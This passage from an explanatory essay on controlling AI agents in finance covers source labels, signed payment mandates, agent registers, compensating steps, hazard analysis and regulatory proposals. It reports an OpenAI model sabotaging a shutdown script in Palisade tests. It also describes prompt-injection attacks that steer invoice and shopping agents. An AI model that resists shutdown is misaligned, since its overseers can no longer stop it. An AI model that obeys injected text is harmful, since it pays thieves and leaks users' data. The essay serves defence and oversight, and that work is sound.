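sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

The account number therefore keeps its label however many steps it goes through, and the company doesn't have to recognise malicious emails. Tracking labels is a practical way to enforce the stricter kind of information-flow rule that Schneider's result still allows.

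CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. (The first version of their paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

The proof guarantees only that outside text can't rewrite the program and that no tool call breaks the policy. The second model could still misread the amount, and the policy itself could be a bad one. The thief's note about a new bank account is a lie rather than a hidden instruction, so only the rule in step 4 stops it. If the policy sends too many harmless cases to a person, approval fatigue returns.

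The design also can't handle tasks whose steps depend on what the outside text says. If the instruction is "Do what the supplier asks in this email", the planning model has no steps to plan. An instruction to deal with invoices is easier, since the program can include branches for a missing order or a wrong amount, but a supplier will eventually write something that no branch covers.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 paper by Foerster and colleagues, applied the same separation to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. When the whole plan was fixed in advance, they kept at most 57% of the performance of leading agents. The paper also describes a new attack, in which someone alters the screen so that the agent takes a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. A thief might try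 this with an invoice by faking whatever makes the program take its "already confirmed" branch.

Even with those losses, the alternatives look worse. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which relied on filters, special prompts or extra training. They adapted each attack to the defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

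### Signed payment mandates

A shopping agent raises a related problem, because the bank that pays has never seen the customer's instructions. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other companies in September 2025. The protocol addresses this problem with mandates, which are digital documents that state what the agent may buy and carry the customer's cryptographic signature. The customer signs the finished basket if they are present, or signs their instructions beforehand if the agent will shop alone.

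For the grocery agent, the customer could sign a mandate in March for up to €80 a week, at food shops, until December. When the agent orders coffee for €24 in June, the bank or card network would accept the payment only if:

the signature is valid AND *V* + 24 ≤ 80 AND the seller is a food shop AND the mandate hasn't expired

Here *V* is the amount the agent has already spent that week. The signature on a mandate for repeated purchases only prevents anyone from changing its terms, so the mandate also needs a check that accounts for earlier purchases.

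Mandates let a customer give approval before the amount and payee are known. They would also help in the dispute over the €70 of wine, since the bank could read what the customer had agreed to. But under the EU's current authentication rules, a mandate signed in March still doesn't count as the authentication code for the payment in June.

Some instructions can't be written as conditions that software can check. A bank can test whether €24 is within the limit, but not whether the coffee is good or whether the agent chose it for a sensible reason. *Whispers of Wealth*, a 2026 paper, reports attacks on a shopping agent built with Google's protocol. Some prompts extracted the user's private data, and others, planted in product descriptions, changed which products the agent ranked highest. A customer could therefore pay for an attacker's product under a valid mandate.

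There is little evidence yet on how well mandates reduce losses in real shops. Mandates also require shops, banks and card networks to adopt compatible systems, and customers to specify more. A customer who tires of setting limits can sign a very broad mandate, which offers about as much protection as giving the agent their card.

### Agent identities and registers

A signature shows who gave the instruction, and an agent identity adds which software is carrying it out and who is responsible for that software. The invoice company could give its agent a separate login instead of a clerk's, and record the agent's owner, model version, tools and permissions. The logs would then separate the agent's edits from the clerk's, and the company could cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

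When agents act across companies, the bank needs to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, is exploring this in Project SAGE. The Paypers' *HKMA launches Project SAGE and agentic finance group* reports that the project covers "know your agent" checks on an agent's identity and on the authority its user has delegated to it. These are named after "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify someone's identity when they open an account.

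The comparison with a customer's passport is imperfect because a person stays much the same after showing one. An agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", according to the Financial Stability Board's final guidance on AI, published in October 2026 and quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A register entry can therefore be wrong a day after someone writes it. The company can prevent part of this by routing every tool call through a gateway that blocks any tool missing from the entry. The gateway won't catch changes to the agent's stored notes unless the entry also records which version the agent is using.

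It also isn't clear what counts as one agent. If the company runs 50 copies, giving each its own identity helps an investigator find the one that made a mistake. But limits and histories should belong to the company, because separate histories would reopen the loophole Brewer and Nash warned about.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A company that finds a problem needs to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. o3 may have been trying to finish its assigned task, and newer models may behave differently, but the company should still be able to revoke the agent's credentials at the gateway, where the agent can't change anything.

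Stopping in the middle of a task can leave things in a bad state, such as a supplier's record with a thief's account number in it. Database engineers had a similar problem with long transactions. In *Sagas*, published in 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed pairing each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating step *C*ᵢ that cancels its effect. If the task stops after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

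*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

If the invoice agent edits bank details, the compensating step is to restore the old ones, and if it makes a promise by email, the step is to send a correction. A completed payment has no reliable compensating step, because the company can only ask for the money back. The company can create one by holding payments for a day so that it can still cancel them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway similarly delayed deletions by 48 hours.

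Holding a payment for a day gives the reviewer a day to check it instead of two seconds, so the control depends much less on the reviewer keeping pace. The hold also delays legitimate payments, and somebody still has to review the held payments during that day, because otherwise it only delays a theft.

### Looking for hazards in the whole system

All these controls require the company to know which sequences are dangerous. One way to search for them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed, so it suits an invoice loss in which each step looked reasonable.

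The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, such as money sent to a thief. They then draw who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For each action in the drawing, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. For a change of bank details, these might be:

| How the action can be unsafe | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when it should | The supplier has moved banks, and the payment goes to a closed account |
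| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | The new account belongs to a thief |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent changes the record before the clerk has phoned |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent updates the sort code but not the account number |

Last, the analysts work out how each case could happen. They would probably notice that the bank's message in step 4 shows only that the payment went through. If the agent treats that as proof that the account is genuine and stores a note saying so, the next payment will go to the thief as well. The company could prevent this by checking the account holder's name with the bank before paying.

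The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in comparisons on real systems, STPA found all the problems older methods found and many more, often in software. Leveson devised the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. There is less evidence for agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers use STPA to find hazards in an agent's workflow, then turn them into enforceable rules about data flows and the order of tool calls. This usefully links the analysis to the checks, but the paper doesn't report a large trial.

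STPA takes skilled people and time, and it doesn't estimate how often anything will go wrong. Its diagram of the system also goes out of date when someone connects a new tool. The work is manageable for an agent with 20 tools, but nobody can finish the diagram for a general office agent that customers can connect to anything.

### Three controls on one invoice

Suppose the company gives its invoice agent source labels, one-task payment tokens, and a one-day hold on payments to any account that changed in the last 30 days. The thief's email then leads to a different trajectory:

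| Step | What the agent tries | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the email | The interpreter labels the new account number "outside email" |
| 2 | Look up the order | The order matches, as before |
| 3 | Save the new bank details | The policy refuses and sends the change to a clerk, who phones the supplier on its old number |
| 4 | Pay £18,400 to the new account | The token names the old account, so the payment fails |
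| 5 | Create a new supplier with the thief's account and pay that | No purchase order exists for the new supplier, so the agent gets no token |

The labels and the token protect against different mistakes. If a developer forgot to label text from attached files, the agent could save the thief's account number at step 3, but the token would still block the payment. Both controls fail if the thief fools the clerk on the phone, because the clerk would approve the change and later tokens would name the thief's account. The hold would then be the only control left. It helps if the company also sends a notice to the supplier's old email address, so that the real supplier has a day to object.

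The clerk spends 40 minutes a day on the phone, for four changes of bank details at ten minutes a call. A supplier that really has moved banks gets paid a day late for its first month. The other suppliers shouldn't notice a difference. None of the three controls would catch a genuine supplier that bills for boxes it never delivered, so the company still has to match invoices to deliveries.

### What Singapore, the Financial Stability Board and Hong Kong propose

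Authorities have begun to recommend many of these controls, mostly without making them compulsory. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four parts:

- Companies should assess the risks first and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- People should remain meaningfully accountable, with approval required at significant checkpoints.
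- Companies should use technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before release and access only to approved services.
- Users should receive enough information and training to use agents responsibly.

The order makes sense for agents because a company has to set some limits before it can test one. The framework also recommends giving agents identities and linking them to someone responsible.

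The Financial Stability Board (FSB) took a broader approach in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which contains 12 practices for all kinds of AI in finance. Four concern the whole organisation, including the role of its board and who is accountable for what. The other eight apply over the life of an AI system and cover subjects such as selection, data, performance, human oversight and outside suppliers. The FSB describes all 12 as a menu and doesn't intend them as an international standard. Smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need only some of them.

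Most of the 12 would apply equally well to the fraud model, but the advice on agents is more specific. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the draft suggested limits on what agents can do, and human approval for high-risk actions such as payments above certain thresholds. Such a threshold applies to each payment separately, so it doesn't limit the total.

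The final version, published on 15 October 2026, has stronger recommendations on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that it describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. A trigger can depend on history, such as whether the payee's bank details changed this month, so this wording allows a more useful check than a threshold on the payment amount.

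Hong Kong's ideas are the most specific about agents but the least settled. The HKMA issued guidance on the same day as the FSB, with nine principles for banks' use of AI that replace its 2019 principles. According to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*, the HKMA also promised a discussion paper on intent-anchored accountability, a registry of material AI agents, and effective ways to intervene.

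The paper followed on 2 November and asks banks how they should govern agents and divide responsibility for them. The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026) reports that the paper also asks whether Hong Kong needs a central register of trusted agents or an industry-wide "know your agent" standard. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026), a response by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, notes that the paper gives preliminary views and creates no new obligations. The paper already proposes telling customers about agents, offering them human help and review, and keeping agents' actions traceable.

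Intent-anchored accountability presumably means judging an agent's actions against what the person or bank wanted it to do. That suits agents better than comparing each action with a list of permitted ones, since an agent can violate that intention using only permitted steps. But someone has to record the intention precisely enough to check actions against it. The instruction "Deal with supplier invoices as they come in" leaves unclear whether the agent may accept new bank details. A signed mandate is one way to record such limits, at least for payments.

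Limiting a registry to material agents would keep it short, as long as banks follow the OCC in judging agents more by what they can do than by how advanced they are. Lai (2026) writes in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's paper, but that smaller banks could have trouble with model governance.

### Should companies treat agents like employees?

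The FSB's June draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, the FSB dropped this idea and said instead that firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways" (quoted by CNA).

Comparing agents to employees is somewhat useful because companies have long given discretion to workers they can't fully predict. A new clerk gets authority to spend a small amount, a supervisor who checks samples of the work, and more freedom after a good record. The company doesn't try to test the clerk on every possible invoice. These controls suit an agent better than a single validation before use. The company can also withdraw an agent's access and give its work to someone else, much as it would dismiss a clerk.

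The first problem with the comparison is speed. A supervisor who reads a clerk's files every Friday might find 50 bad payments. An agent that makes a payment every two seconds could make 50 bad ones in under two minutes, so a weekly review would come far too late.

Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten clerks each have a 1% chance of accepting a certain fraudulent email as genuine, and they judge it independently. The chance that all ten accept it is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. Ten copies of one agent with the same notes and the same 1% chance of error would mostly give the same answer, so the chance that all ten accept the email is close to 1%. Copying also weakens dismissal, because a replacement product built on the same model may behave like the agent the company dismissed.

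A good record is also a less reliable guide to future behavior for an agent than for a clerk, because a supplier can replace the agent's model over a weekend. After a replacement, the company should give the agent the same limits as a new hire.

Segregation of duties works partly because a clerk who wants to steal must persuade a colleague to risk losing their salary or going to prison too. An agent faces neither risk, so the liability stays with the company and its managers. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the authority would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure in its internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

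Limited authority and sampling work well for agents if software enforces the limits and does most of the sampling, but relying on an agent's conscience or fear of consequences does not work well.

### Rules that nobody has written

Every control here enforces a written rule, but some of the rules a company cares about are hard to write. It might want its agent to treat small suppliers fairly, or to avoid embarrassing the firm. An experienced clerk knows not to send a cheerful email when paying a bereaved supplier's invoice. No label or running total captures that, and a company that tried to list every such case would keep having to add new ones after mistakes.

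People may also dispute a rule that the agent followed exactly. Contestability gives the fictional example of Mei Lau, whose loan requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. She earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract. In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts, and a reviewer can correct the mistake using ordinary records. In the other, the bank excludes contracts that can be ended with less than 90 days' notice, and hers requires only 30. The agent's calculation is right, but she wants to know why a 30-day notice period means none of the HK$6,000 counts. Even a perfect record of the agent's steps wouldn't explain that. Someone at the bank has to justify the policy, and someone needs the power to change it.

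### Harm across several firms

A company's controls check only that company's actions. Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends new bank details to 300 customers, and each customer's agent pays £4,000. Even if every customer limits payments to recently changed accounts to £5,000, no payment exceeds the limit, and the thief collects £1.2 million.

The receiving bank can notice this more easily, because it sees 300 companies suddenly start paying a new account. A shared register might also let the first customer who discovers the fraud warn the others. But the law limits what data competitors can share, and in the case of pricing agents, the connection between firms can itself cause the harm. Julia Leung of Hong Kong's SFC warned that agents can disrupt other firms in unintended ways, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026).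 When two firms' agents produce a loss together, each firm's log may contain only reasonable replies to the other firm's agent.

### How tight to make the limits

Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. Suppose the company's daily total of genuine payments roughly follows a normal distribution, with a mean of £600,000 and a standard deviation of £80,000.

| Daily ceiling | How often it blocks genuine payments | What a thief could take on an average day |
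|---|---|---|
| £850,000 | About once in four or five years | £250,000 |
| £700,000 | About two working days a month | £100,000 |

Lowering the ceiling by £150,000 cuts the possible loss by more than half, but suppliers start to complain about late payment. Staff who deal with those complaints may then raise the ceiling or give the agent another way to pay.

The company can often do better by limiting a smaller group of actions. If genuine payments to recently changed accounts rarely exceed £40,000 a day, a daily limit of £50,000 on those payments alone would rarely block genuine ones, and it would cap this kind of fraud at half the amount in the second row. This works because stolen payments have something in common that the company can identify beforehand. If an agent's mistakes could occur anywhere in its work, the company has to choose between a limit that stops a lot of good work and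 one that allows a large loss.
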